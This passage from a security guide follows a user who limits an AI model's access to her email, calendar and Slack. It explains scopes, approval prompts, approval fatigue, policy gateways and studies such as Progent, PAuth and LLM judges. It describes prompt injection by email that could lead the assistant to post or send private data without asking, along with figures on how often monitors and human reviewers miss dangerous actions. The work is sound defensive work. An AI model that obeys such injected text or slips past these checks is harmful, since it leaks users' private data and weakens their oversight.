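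Since no Gmail scope can exclude labels or senders, filtering software or a second account has to keep those messages from the assistant. Maya could block senders known to send codes, but the list would miss a service she joins next month. A list of permitted clients would be safer, but it would hide the first email from a new client, which is probably the one she least wants to miss.

The Indian Express' *Put your AI agents to work with these 5 killer tasks* describes connecting a Gmail account used only for shopping. This works well if the assistant's job is shopping, but Maya wants a summary of her work mail, so an account without that mail would be useless to her.

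Instinct now offers assistants their own email addresses, according to Cadena 3's *Instinct, el asistente de IA viral*. The assistant can use its address to open accounts, so the codes for those accounts needn't pass through the user's mailbox. Users can also forward it individual messages, such as an order confirmation for a return. But like any separate account that can send email, the address adds another way for the user's information to get out.

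Moving login codes out of email is probably the most worthwhile of the four remedies, because it takes some work only once and leaves the summary intact. An authenticator app generates codes on the user's phone, and a passkey replaces the password with a cryptographic key stored on a device or in a password manager. Neither helps if a site still accepts a reset by email, so Maya also has to change the recovery address of her important accounts to a mailbox that no assistant can read.

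Google has begun to reduce the need for emailed codes with Verified Email, a feature that lets Android apps confirm an address through a credential stored on the device, according to Android Authority's *Goodbye, OTPs and magic links*. Apps can use it for sign-ups, account recovery and sensitive changes. For now it covers only consumer Google accounts, not work accounts, and app developers have to adopt it first.

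Metadata-only access gives incomplete protection. Some services put the login code in the subject line, which `gmail.metadata` still shows, and a subject line can also contain a short injected instruction. Maya has already rejected this scope as too narrow for her summary, so she would also lose most of the benefit by using it.

### Maya's accounts together

Maya chose her scopes one service at a time, but the three conditions apply to everything the assistant can use together. Let C(t) be the set of conditions that tool t meets. An assistant with tools t₁ to tₙ meets

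C(t₁) ∪ C(t₂) ∪ … ∪ C(tₙ).

The risk is greatest when this union contains all three, even if no single tool does.

| Tool | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail, read-only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google Calendar, read-only | Yes | Yes, in invitations | No |
| Slack, reading | Yes | Sometimes, from guests or shared channels | No |
| Slack, posting | No | No | Yes |
| Web browsing | No | Yes | Yes |

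Maya's read-only Gmail connection meets two of the conditions, and `chat:write` adds the third. An email from a stranger could now cause the assistant to post a client's contract terms in Slack. If the channel includes a guest or people from another company, the terms would be visible outside the firm. Even a post that only colleagues see could reveal a salary or a medical appointment. Maya has told the assistant to ask before posting, but an injected instruction could tell it to post without asking, and the assistant might follow it.

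She considers using one assistant for mail and another for Slack. This would separate her mail from the posting tool, as long as the two share no memory and can't message each other. Giving them separate names doesn't guarantee this. Mint's *Personal AI agents are great* describes an agent with read-only access to a user's bank accounts that posted his balances in his company's Slack. The Slack assistant could also meet all three conditions by itself, because it would read private conversations, see messages from guests and be able to post.

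For the morning summary, Maya replaces the Slack connector with one that requests only the reading scopes. When she repeats her test, Slack returns `missing_scope`. She also turns off web browsing for the assistant. The remaining way for data to leak is through the summary itself, so she blocks outside images where the app allows it and opens links from the original emails instead of the summary.

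Maya then changes the recovery address for her bank, domain registrar and other important accounts to a second mailbox, which she doesn't connect to anything. The assistant can still read every client email, and its provider may keep copies. She accepts that exposure because she can't get the summary without it, but she leaves her private Gmail account disconnected.

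## Setting the assistant to ask before it acts

After a few weeks, Maya tires of copying suggested replies out of the morning summary and wants the assistant to send some of them. Her list already marks sending as "ask first", but no scope can enforce that. For such cases, most assistants offer an approval prompt, in which the harness requests the user's consent before it runs a single action.

### From the tool call to the click

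1. The model produces a tool call, for instance `send_message` with a recipient, a subject and a text.
2. The harness holds the call and looks up the setting for that tool. The setting may let the call run, block it or require consent. Some harnesses also have a second model judge how risky the call is.
3. If the call needs consent, the harness pauses the run and shows the user a card that describes the action.
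4. If the user agrees, the harness runs the call through the connector. If the user refuses, the harness drops the call and reports the refusal to the model.
5. The model continues from there. After a refusal it may try something else, so a rejected email can come back as a calendar invitation.

As the AuthorizationBench results suggested, a prompt from the harness is more reliable than an instruction to ask.

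But the token allows the assistant to send email even before the user approves. Gmail would accept the same request without that approval, because nothing in the request shows whether a person agreed to it. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* similarly says that its settings control when ChatGPT asks and don't change the app's existing access.

The limit holds only in the software where the user set it. In *Claude*, a note for software developers, Hartherz (2026) explains how to block a connector's writing tools in Claude's web and desktop apps, but warns that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, does not apply those settings when it runs in a terminal. Because the connection still has full permissions, someone who blocks sending in the app and later opens Claude Code in a terminal may have no block at all.

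### How Claude's Gmail connector learned to send

In December 2025, Claude could search and read Gmail but not create or change emails, according to Anthropic's *Using the Gmail and Google Calendar Integrations*. Anthropic later added drafts and labels, but users still had to send every email themselves. *Is it safe to connect Claude to Gmail?* (Choubey, 2026) described the connector that way on 14 August. Five days later, OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Gains Autonomous Gmail Email Sending, Raising Potential Risks* (2026) recorded that Claude could send, reply to and forward emails, without asking if the user allowed it. Claude asked first by default, Schoon reported at the launch in *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval*.

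Google's consent screen seems to have listed permission to send email before Claude could send any. O'Callaghan wrote *Claude Gmail integration* when the connector could only draft emails. She reports that the screen included permission to send them and that Anthropic explained it hadn't switched that function on. Choubey's description of the screen mentions drafts but not sending, though he may have shortened it, because in his own table of scopes `gmail.compose` covers both.

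The screen O'Callaghan saw described the token accurately. Gmail has no scope that allows drafting without sending, and even the scope for drafting inside an add-on also allows sending. People who connected Gmail for drafts had therefore probably given Anthropic a token that already allowed sending. When Anthropic added the sending tools, Google had no reason to ask them for permission again.

In terms of the permission gap, P grew while D stayed the same. An instruction written in the spring may not cover sending because the product couldn't send. Other instructions now have a different effect. "Reply to Tom" used to leave a draft in Gmail, but Anthropic's launch text, which Schoon quotes, says that Claude "drafts and sends the response". Without an approval prompt, the same instruction now sends Tom an email. Maya's rule against unlisted actions gives her some protection here, and such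 a rule is worth stating even for things an assistant can't yet do.

She can't rely on a single page of documentation to find out what the Gmail connector can do. In early December 2026, a setup guide from Anthropic still described it as read-only, although the company's help page had covered sending for months. The list of tools is a better guide. Composio's *How to Send and Manage Gmail Emails from Claude* names five tools in the old connector, of which only `create_draft` changed anything in the mailbox. Anthropic's current directory page, *Gmail*, lists 24 tools. Judging by their names, 18 of them change something, including `send_message`, `forward`, `trash_thread` and `create_filter`.

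### When "needs approval" stops meaning a prompt

The default changed again within about ten weeks. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that Auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, an automated check reviews each action in place of the user. At the end of October, Anthropic still stated on its help page that Claude asks before sending. By late November, it had added "outside Auto mode" to that sentence. In Auto mode, Claude can now send emails without asking unless the check flags them as risky or the user's organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions.

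This makes the names of the settings misleading. Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you*, which predates the October change, lists read-only tools as starting at "Always allow" and tools that write or delete as starting at "Needs approval". Hartherz had already noted in July that "Needs approval" amounts to permission once Auto mode is on. A user who followed Engadget's guide in September could start a new session in November, find every setting unchanged and still get no prompt before Claude sends an email.

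To approve each email herself, Maya would have to choose Manual mode or set the sending tools to "Always ask", where Claude offers that option. Claude's browser extension also has a third mode, Skip. Anthropic says that in this mode Claude doesn't pause and nothing checks its actions. The training course *2.2 Modes and Governance* says that Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, asks before permanently deleting files even in Skip mode. That wouldn't necessarily help with mail, since moving a message to the trash doesn't yet delete it permanently.

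According to Anthropic, the owner of a Team or Enterprise account can set individual tools or whole groups of tools to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", and members can't loosen these settings. "Blocked" is the safest setting for an action that nobody needs, because neither a tired user nor an automated check can approve it.

### ChatGPT's four settings

OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four settings for connected apps. Applied to the actions on Maya's list, they work roughly as follows.

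| Setting | Read mail | Add a label or write a draft | Send an email or invite a guest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Allow read actions | Runs | Asks | Asks |
| Allow low-risk actions | Runs if ChatGPT rates it low-risk | Runs if ChatGPT rates it low-risk | May ask or refuse |
| Allow all actions | Runs | Runs | Runs |

"Allow low-risk actions" applies unless another setting or policy overrides it, so most people will have it. OpenAI judges risk by whether an action affects another service, exposes sensitive information or is hard to undo. Its examples include sending emails and invitations, which matches how Maya sorted her list. They also include creating or editing a record, and a draft might count as one. She would have to test how ChatGPT treats drafts and labels.

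"Allow read actions" is more predictable because it depends on the type of action, not on a judgement about each case. "Allow all actions" is available only for some individual apps and accounts, not as a setting for the whole account.

Users can also change the settings from the approval card. Besides allowing or refusing an action, the user may be able to choose "Allow low-risk actions", which approves the current action and lets later low-risk actions run through the same account. "Always allow" goes further, though OpenAI doesn't offer it to members of managed workspaces or for actions that need extra safety review. A user hurrying to send one email can therefore give standing permission for later actions.

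In a company, the administrator also decides which actions are available at all. According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, administrators can enable an app's read and write actions separately, if the app supports this. For actions that the app adds later, they can enable all of them, only read actions, or none.

That last choice addresses what happened with Claude's Gmail connector. If an administrator had chosen "Disable new actions" for a mail app that could only draft, a new sending tool would have stayed off until someone reviewed it. The setting doesn't affect actions that are already on. It also doesn't withdraw any consent users have given to Google or Microsoft, so the token keeps its wide access even while the action is disabled.

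### How a tool comes to count as read-only

Most of these settings depend on whether someone has sorted the tools correctly. Claude's connectors use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking assistants to other software. When a harness connects, the connector supplies a list of its tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it accepts. The connector's developer can also add annotations, which are short statements about how a tool behaves.

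| Annotation | What it states | If the developer leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't change anything | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite something | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with an open range of outside parties, such as the web | True |

By default, a tool without annotations counts as one that writes, may destroy data and reaches outsiders. But annotations are only hints, and under the protocol a harness should not trust them unless it trusts the connector. The protocol includes no check that an annotation matches what the tool's code does.

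The developer may annotate a tool incorrectly, or change it later without updating the annotation. Anthropic's directory page warns that the company can't verify that developers' tools will work as intended or stay the same. A harness can also ignore the annotations and sort the tools by its own rules. Anthropic's help page describes the two groups but not how tools are sorted into them.

Suppose Maya's calendar connector wrongly marks `create_event` as read-only. The mistake does no harm if her token can only read, because Google refuses the call. But if the token can edit events, the harness puts the tool under "Always allow", and guests receive invitations that Maya never saw. If ChatGPT took its classification from the same annotation, the mistake could also enable `create_event` when an administrator had chosen to enable only new read actions. Wrongly marking a search tool as writing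 would merely be annoying, because Maya would get a prompt for every search.

A tool that fetches web pages changes nothing, so its `readOnlyHint` can correctly be true, but the tool can still leak private text. Maya needs to consider `openWorldHint` as well before she lets a "read-only" tool run without asking her. Labels also apply to whole tools, so emailing her own second address has the same label as emailing her biggest client.

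### How people answer many prompts

Approval prompts help only if people read them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve after enough requests. The company's figures come from programming, where the agent asks before it runs a command.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. This is weak evidence of fatigue, because most commands are probably harmless and a careful reader would approve those too. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, compared with 3% of single actions. They may read plans more closely, but a plan also contains more to disagree with. Users' settings are stronger evidence of fatigue. Anthropic found that 62% of users had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for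 shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

The company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a programming session, the research vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The automated check behind Auto mode judged the same commands. Anthropic reports the totals, along with how many commands only the tester caught and how many only the check caught. The numbers caught by both and by neither can be worked out by subtraction.

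| | Check blocked it | Check let it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the check caught 89%. Together they would have caught 943, or 89.6%, so the testers would have added almost nothing to the check. The testers also got worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

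Anthropic was about to make Auto mode the default when it published these results, and several features of the experiment may have favoured the check. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake. A shell command is also harder to read than an email, and Maya doesn't need technical knowledge to see that a message is going to the wrong Tom. Her rate could be much better than 13.6%, but it would probably still fall as the number of prompts grows.

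Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in Auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and the difference doesn't show that approval prompts cause harm or that the check prevents it.

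The check missed 12% of synthetic attacks in tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 prompt injections ten times each against three Claude models in Auto mode, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with all checks off, so most of the resistance in that test came from the models themselves.

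Anthropic designed the check in Claude Code to stop actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Every email to a client is irreversible and leaves that environment, so a useful check for mail has to let most of them through. It might well stop an email that forwards Maya's contracts to a stranger. It is much less likely to stop a polite reply to the right client that quotes last year's price, because only Maya knows the price has changed. She has good reason to keep the prompt for outgoing mail and use an automated check alongside it. Anthropic similarly still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

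### A morning with 162 actions

Suppose on a busy morning the assistant reads 120 items, adds 30 labels, writes 6 drafts, creates 2 events with guests and sends 4 emails. That makes 162 actions, and the number of prompts depends on the rule Maya chooses. The last column shows how much time she has for each prompt if she divides five minutes equally among them.

| The harness asks about | Prompts | Time for each prompt |
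|---|---|---|
| Every action | 162 | 1.9 seconds |
| Every change (labels, drafts, events, emails) | 42 | 7.1 seconds |
| Outward actions (events with guests, emails) | 6 | 50 seconds |

The first rule matches "Always ask" in ChatGPT. The second matches "Allow read actions", or the default settings that Engadget describes for Claude when Auto mode is off. To get the third in Claude, Maya would set labels and drafts to "Always allow".

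Asking before every action protects the user least when the assistant sends email, where she needs protection most, even though it looks like the most cautious rule. The assistant has to read a thread before it can answer it, so the prompts for emails tend to come late in the session. By then she may have clicked "Allow" well over a hundred times. A person can read a short email and check its address in fifty seconds, but not in two.

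Fatigue also changes the earlier calculation of when a question is worthwhile, which assumed that Maya always answers correctly. Let d be the probability that she refuses an unwanted action when she sees the prompt. As before, θ is the probability that she wants the action, c⁺ the cost of an unwanted one and q the cost of asking. Compared with letting the action run, a prompt is worthwhile when

d(1 − θ)c⁺ > q.

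With the earlier invented numbers for an email (θ = 0.9, c⁺ = 90 and q = 1), she has to catch more than one in nine unwanted emails, or about 11%. The testers' early rate of 17% would be enough, but their late rate of 5% would not. For a label with c⁺ = 1, the left side can't exceed 0.1, so a prompt isn't worthwhile even if she never makes a mistake. Every unnecessary prompt about a label also lowers d for the emails that follow.

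She could reduce the number further by approving all four emails on one screen. This works if she can read each email in full and refuse one without refusing the rest. A single button under "Send 4 replies?" would save time because she would no longer be reviewing the emails.

### What she has to see before she agrees

A card that says "Claude wants to use Gmail" gives Maya nothing to judge. For an email, she needs four things:

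- **Recipients:** every full address, including those in copy and blind copy. A display name can hide a wrong address, and a reply may go to everyone on the thread.
- **Full text:** the subject and the whole message, including any quoted thread. A forwarded email may have two new lines above a month of private correspondence.
- **Attachments:** the name of each file and a way to open it, since `contract_final.pdf` could be another client's contract.
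- **Account:** the address that the email comes from, if she has connected more than one.

For an event, the card should show the details that Maya's list already requires, plus the time zone and whether Google will email the guests. The harness should fill in these details from the tool call. If it shows the model's summary instead, Maya may approve "a short reply to Tom confirming Thursday" when the call contains different text and a second recipient.

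Her consent then has to apply to exactly what she saw. Suppose she approves a reply that offers Thursday, and the model changes it to Friday before the harness sends it. If the harness has recorded only that she approved `send_message`, Friday goes out with her approval. A stricter harness records a fingerprint of the content. Let x be everything on the card, including the account and the attached files, and let H be a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short code that in practice changes whenever the data does. The harness stores H(x) when she clicks. Just before it makes the call, it computes H(x′) from the current content and continues only if

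H(x′) = H(x).

If the codes differ, she gets a new prompt. The approval should also work only once, or a model that repeats the call after an error could send the same email twice.

A saved draft can change after the user approves it. Gmail lets an app send a draft by its ID, which stays the same when someone edits the text. If Maya approves draft 17 at 9:00 and the assistant rewrites it at 9:05, the harness could send text she hasn't approved. To prevent this, the harness would have to fetch the draft again and compare it with the version she approved, or send the approved text as a new message.

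An approval can also become outdated even if the draft hasn't changed. OpenAI lets users start a task when a new Gmail message arrives, and the task pauses at any action that needs approval until the user reviews that action. If Maya returns from lunch to a reply awaiting approval, the client may have written again in the meantime, and the reply may no longer answer the latest message. A well-designed harness would check the thread and show her any messages that arrived after the assistant wrote the reply.

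### Maya's approval settings

Maya keeps the morning summary on its read-only token. It runs before she sits down, when nobody could answer an approval prompt, and it doesn't need approval because it can't change anything. For replies, she opens a separate session in Claude's app with a Gmail connection that can send mail and a calendar connection that can create events. That session combines private mail, text from strangers and a way to contact outsiders, so she starts it only when she is at her desk and leaves web browsing off.

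| Tools in the reply session | Setting |
|---|---|
| Search and read mail, read the calendar | Always allow |
| Add a label, write a draft | Always allow |
| Send, reply, create an event with guests | Always ask, in Manual mode |
| Remove a label, forward, trash, mark as spam, create a filter | Blocked |

The connector has separate tools for adding and removing labels, although the Gmail scopes don't distinguish between the two. Archiving a message or marking it as read removes a label, so by blocking the removal tool, Maya prevents both changes through that tool while still letting the assistant sort her mail. Her rule that new labels must begin with "AI" remains an instruction that she can't enforce, because the setting covers the whole tool and not the name of the label.

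Before she uses the session for real mail, she tries it on her test accounts. She asks for an email to her second address and checks that a card appears with the full address and text. She refuses it and checks the sent folder to confirm that nothing was sent. Then she edits a draft before approving it and sees whether the app asks again. She also starts a new session, because Anthropic changed the default for new sessions, and repeats the test whenever a tool is added.

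These settings give her six prompts on the morning with 162 actions. The settings apply only to calls made through this app, so Google would still accept an email from any other program with the same token.

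## Checking each action before it reaches the account

Maya's approval settings work in only one app. A policy gateway is software between the assistant and the account that checks each action against fixed rules. It removes this weakness because only the gateway holds the token. The assistant sends it a tool call, such as a draft reply to Tom, and the gateway makes the request to Gmail only if the rules allow it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of research systems, describes this role as that of a custodian, which holds the credentials and carries out only operations that match a valid grant.

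A gateway can check the details of a call, which a scope can't do. It can compare each recipient with a list, limit a search to one client's mail, or block a message that Maya hasn't seen. So it can hold a broader token than she would give the assistant.

### Hiding, refusing and rewriting

| Method | What the gateway does | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding a tool | Leaves it out of the list that the assistant receives | The list contains no `send_message` | A program that knows the name can still try it |
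| Refusing a call | Returns an error and sends nothing to Gmail | A draft to an unknown address | The task may stop halfway |
| Rewriting a call | Changes the call, then carries it out | A search that covers only one client's mail | The assistant may not know that the call changed |

Hiding a tool keeps the model from considering it but doesn't block calls to it. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) points out that a hidden tool that can still be called needs a check on each call. An agent with a terminal could write the request itself, and an email with injected instructions could supply the tool's name. The gateway therefore has to refuse every call that its rules don't explicitly allow.

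Designers disagree about how much a refusal should explain. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) returns the reason by default, so that the agent can correct the call and finish the task. Millstone and colleagues return only an unexplained failure, which reveals nothing about the rules. For Maya, a sensible compromise is to return "recipient not on the list" without printing the whole list, because the list would help an attacker find an address that the gateway accepts.

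Rewriting a request works better for reading mail than for sending it. If the assistant searches for `invoice OR contract` and the gateway adds `from:client@example.com` without putting brackets around the assistant's words, the restriction may apply to only one of the two terms. Even with brackets, a query that contains its own closing bracket could escape the restriction. Millstone and colleagues require the gateway to refuse a search if it can't guarantee that the added condition applies to all of it. A simpler safeguard is to check the sender of every message Gmail returns before passing it on.

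The gateway can also edit the service's responses. It could withhold messages that look like login codes, although pattern matching will miss some. Silently changing outgoing mail is riskier. If the gateway removes a forbidden address and sends the email to the other recipients, the assistant may report that everyone received it. Millstone and colleagues let a gateway omit a field only where the service's rules make the omission harmless. Otherwise, the gateway refuses the call. Likewise, if any recipient of an email is forbidden, the gateway should not send it to anyone.

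### Maya's draft-only gateway

Maya wants suggested replies to appear in Gmail as drafts. Gmail has no scope that allows drafting without sending, so the gateway has to block sending. A colleague who programs sets up the gateway for her.

1. The gateway runs on a separate computer that the assistant can't log in to. It holds a token with `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.compose`, so the gateway itself could also send.
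2. The assistant receives three tools: `search_mail`, `read_message` and `create_draft`. The gateway's code calls Gmail's function for creating drafts and contains no call to the functions for sending.
3. `create_draft` accepts only the message that the draft answers and the text of the reply. The gateway fills in the address itself, using the sender of the original message. It ignores the "Reply-To" field, with which a sender can direct answers to a different address.
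4. The gateway offers no tool for changing or deleting a draft, although the token permits both. The assistant therefore can't alter a draft that Maya wrote herself.
5. Any other call gets an error. If the gateway can't load its rules, it refuses everything.
6. The gateway logs each call and its decision where the assistant can't edit them.

She then disconnects the assistant's old Gmail connector and revokes its token. To test the gateway, her colleague sends it a `send_message` request directly.

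The third step keeps the assistant from choosing a wrong address by not letting it choose addresses at all. The step also rules out new conversations and replies to several people, so Maya writes those herself.

Of her ten original actions, the assistant can now search mail, read mail and write drafts, and it still has read-only access to her calendar and Slack. Sending is no longer in P, although Gmail would still accept a send request from the gateway.

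### Adding a tool that sends

For her reply sessions, Maya wants some emails to go out as soon as she approves them. The gateway gets a fourth tool, `send_message`, which sends a message only if it is identical to the one she approved and every recipient is on a list she maintains. Each approval works once and expires after ten minutes.

She approves messages on a page that the gateway sends to her phone. The page shows the full message, and the gateway stores a fingerprint of it when she approves. Typing "approved" in the chat has no effect, because the assistant could type that too.

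```text
send_message(message, approval_id):
    lock the approval record
    a = the approval with this approval_id

    refuse "no approval"       if a is missing
    refuse "recipient"         if any To, Cc or Bcc address is not on the list
    refuse "message changed"   if fingerprint(message) ≠ a.fingerprint
    refuse "already used"      if a.used
    refuse "expired"           if now > a.time + 10 minutes

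    a.used = true
    send the message through Gmail
```

The fingerprint already covers the addresses, but the list of recipients also protects Maya from her own mistakes. If she approves a message to `tom@c1ient.example` without noticing the digit in the name, the gateway still refuses it because that address isn't on the list.

Suppose she approves a reply at 9:00 that offers Tom "Thursday at 3". The assistant then makes three calls with that approval.

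| Check | 9:02, "Friday at 3" | 9:04, "Thursday at 3" | 9:12, "Thursday at 3" again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval exists | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recipient is on the list | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Message matches | No | Yes | Yes |
| Approval is unused | – | Yes | No |
| Ten minutes have not passed | – | Yes | – |
| Result | Refused | Sent | Refused |

The refusal at 9:02 doesn't use up the approval, because only the exact message can pass. The call at 9:12 might come from a harness that lost its connection and tried again.

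The lock on the first line prevents two calls that arrive together from using the same approval, which could happen if both checked the approval before either marked it as used. The gateway also marks the approval as used before it contacts Gmail. If the connection then fails, Maya may have to approve the message again. She should check her sent folder first, because Gmail may have sent the message before the connection broke.

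Instead of Claude's own Gmail connector, Maya uses the draft-only gateway for the morning summary and the version with `send_message` for her reply sessions. The gateway covers only mail, so her calendar invitations still depend on the app's approval prompts.

### Who turns the user's words into rules

Maya and her colleague wrote these rules by hand. Millstone and colleagues, who work at the data company Redpanda, also leave the rules to people. The party responsible for a data source sets the most that any agent may do there, and whoever builds an agent can only narrow it. If S is the owner's policy, B the builder's and T(·) the set of exchanges with the service that a policy allows, then

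T(S and B) ⊆ T(S).

A careless builder can therefore make an agent less useful but can't give it more authority than the owner allowed. For Maya, the owner's policy might prohibit deleting, and the policy for the morning session might also prohibit sending.

They tested a prototype with 71 tasks on simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems for tracking work. In the main comparison, every agent received written rules for handling data, but only some worked through the gateway. A run failed if protected data reached the agent or appeared in its answer, or if a forbidden action went through. The failure rate fell from 57.6% without the gateway to 0.2% with it. Counting each group of related tasks equally reduces the drop to 41.2 percentage points.

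The gateway also reduced the share of runs in which the agents did what the user asked, from 79.1% to 60.9%, although some of the successes without it had involved a leak. The share that was both useful and safe rose by 21.8 points, again with each group weighted equally. These results support the gateway for reading and for simple changes. They don't test a rule like Maya's for sending, because the evaluation didn't include releasing held actions after a human approved them.

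If a person writes a wrong rule, the gateway still enforces it. Software can detect rules that contradict each other or never take effect, but not rules that differ from what the owner meant. Omitting an action or a data field from the description of a service can also leave a gap.

In Progent, a language model reads the user's task and writes rules for which tools the agent may call and with what arguments. Ordinary software then checks every call against those rules. For the task "Tell Tom whether Thursday works", the model might allow the agent to read Thursday's calendar and email Tom. The model may propose new rules as the agent learns more, and instructions injected through an email could influence those proposals.

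Shi and colleagues therefore have an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can hold together, compare the old rules R with the new rules R′. Let A(R) be the set of calls that R allows. The new rules take effect automatically only if

A(R′) ⊆ A(R).

Anything else counts as an expansion, which needs approval. Replacing Tom with a stranger is an expansion even though the number of permitted recipients stays the same, because the new rules allow a call that the old ones didn't. Only 6% of updates in the tests were expansions, so a person would rarely have to decide.

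They tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the emails, files and web pages that an agent reads.

| Set-up on AgentDojo | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| Rules written once from the user's task | 2.5% |
| Rules updated, every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| Rules updated, a careful person reviews the first rules and every expansion | 0% |

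Most of the benefit came from the first set of rules, which the model wrote before it received any outside text. On another benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The attacks that still succeeded mostly used tools whose names and descriptions resembled those of tools the task needed.

These tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted attacks better even without Progent, with a success rate for attacks of 6.8%, which Progent lowered to 0.5%. Progent may therefore help current models less. Shi and colleagues also allowed non-sensitive reading tools throughout the AgentDojo tests, so the results don't show much about whether Progent prevents unnecessary reading.

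If the model writes rules that are too narrow, the agent can't finish the task. The solver doesn't detect rules that are too broad, because it only compares new rules with old ones. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that malicious text in a tool's result may lead Progent to loosen its limits. The approval step blocks this only if the person approving expansions reads them, and approval fatigue makes that less certain, even with so few requests.

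In PAuth, proposed by Sharma and colleagues, each service does the translation itself. If the task is "pay a quarter of my Citi balance using my Chase account", a model at Chase translates it into simple code, and fixed software uses that code to work out the one transfer Chase should expect. Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent can't alter it. If the balance is $1,200, Chase accepts a payment of $300 to Citi but asks the user about a payment of $301. The model receives only the task and descriptions of the available tools, so an injected email can't influence the translation.

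PAuth's perfect score depended on complete instructions. With the original wording of the same 100 tasks, 71 passed without a question to the user. The other 29 led to a question because they omitted a value or referred to a file or message. PAuth still let no adversarial call through without the user's consent. Many email tasks resemble those 29, since "answer Tom's question" depends on what Tom wrote.

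Sharma and colleagues expect translation errors to cause mainly extra questions, because a call that matches no rule goes to the user. This is plausible when the translation gets an amount or recipient wrong, but less convincing when it leaves out a condition. If "pay the invoice if Anna has approved it" becomes "pay the invoice", the payment matches the rule whether or not Anna has approved it. The agent may also misread an ambiguous request in the same way as the service's model, in which case the mistaken action passes the check. Two team members inspected the rules for all 100 complete tasks and found no errors, but those tasks were unusually clear.

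### Fixed rules or a second model

A second model can check each request directly, in place of written rules. El Helou, Troiani and colleagues (2025), in *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching*, put this model in the server that issues access tokens. A trusted proxy passes on the user's original words, the agent requests scopes, and the model checks whether each one fits the task. The token contains only the scopes that passed.

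The test set uses 12 public connectors, with tasks that need one, two or three tools. Most of the wrong requests were for another tool from the same connector. The judge was GPT-4o.

| Tools the task needs | Needed tools that the judge refused | Unneeded tools that it granted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | about 7% |
| 2 | 18% | about 10% |
| 3 | 43% | about 13% |

The last column is calculated from the published accuracy and recall, assuming that half of the requests were wrong. That assumption also fits the published precision. A task needs all its tools, so the chance of a refusal rises with each one. If the judge grants each of three needed tools with probability 0.57, independently of the others, all three pass in only 0.57³, or about 19%, of tasks. El Helou and colleagues report a combined false refusal rate of 78%, close to the 81% this predicts.

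On a public data set whose tasks state the steps more explicitly, the judge refused only 14% of needed tools for three-tool tasks but granted about 22% of unneeded ones. A stricter method, which compares the requested tool with a description of the ideal one, granted almost no unneeded tools but refused 45% of needed ones, even for tasks with a single tool. A newer model might make fewer errors of both kinds.

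This judge checks only a tool's name and description, so it can't tell an email to Tom from an email to a stranger. Other judges, such as the one behind Claude's Auto mode, check the whole call. That check let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment.

| | Fixed rules | A second model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Missed breaches | None that the rules describe correctly, but any harm done through permitted calls | Some, and a different wording may change the answer |
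| False refusals | Every legitimate action that the author didn't foresee | Variable, and more frequent when a task needs several tools |
| Delay | Hardly any, since the gateway compares text, numbers and times | One extra model call for each action |
| Upkeep | Someone has to revise the rules when clients, tasks or tools change | Someone has to test the judge again when the model changes |

Rules did better where researchers could state the breach exactly, as in Kanchi's simulation. In the AgentDojo tests, Shi and colleagues also tried three models trained to detect prompt injection, and all three missed many attacks and raised many false alarms. The team's rules on recipients and other details also worked better than a simpler defence in which a model chose in advance which tools to allow. That defence had to block email completely or allow it to any address.

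The delay depends on how many actions the judge checks. If each judgement takes two seconds, an invented but reasonable figure, judging all 162 actions of Maya's busy morning adds almost five and a half minutes, while judging only her four outgoing emails adds eight seconds.

Rules about what the assistant may read also need upkeep, because they depend on a description of which field in a tool's results contains what. Millstone and colleagues cite a count of 1,856 tools on popular open-source connectors, of which only 234 came with a description of how their results are structured. For the others, someone has to write the description and keep it up to date. Maya's gateway avoids much of this work because it supports only a few mail functions.

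The two methods can also work together, as long as the judge can only hold or refuse calls that the rules allow. Suppose the rules miss 10% of unwanted emails and the judge misses 11%. If their errors are independent, both miss only about 1%. But the combination also stops more good emails. If the rules wrongly stop 3% and the judge 5%, together they stop 1 − 0.97 × 0.95, or about 8%. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a polite email with last year's price would probably pass both checks.

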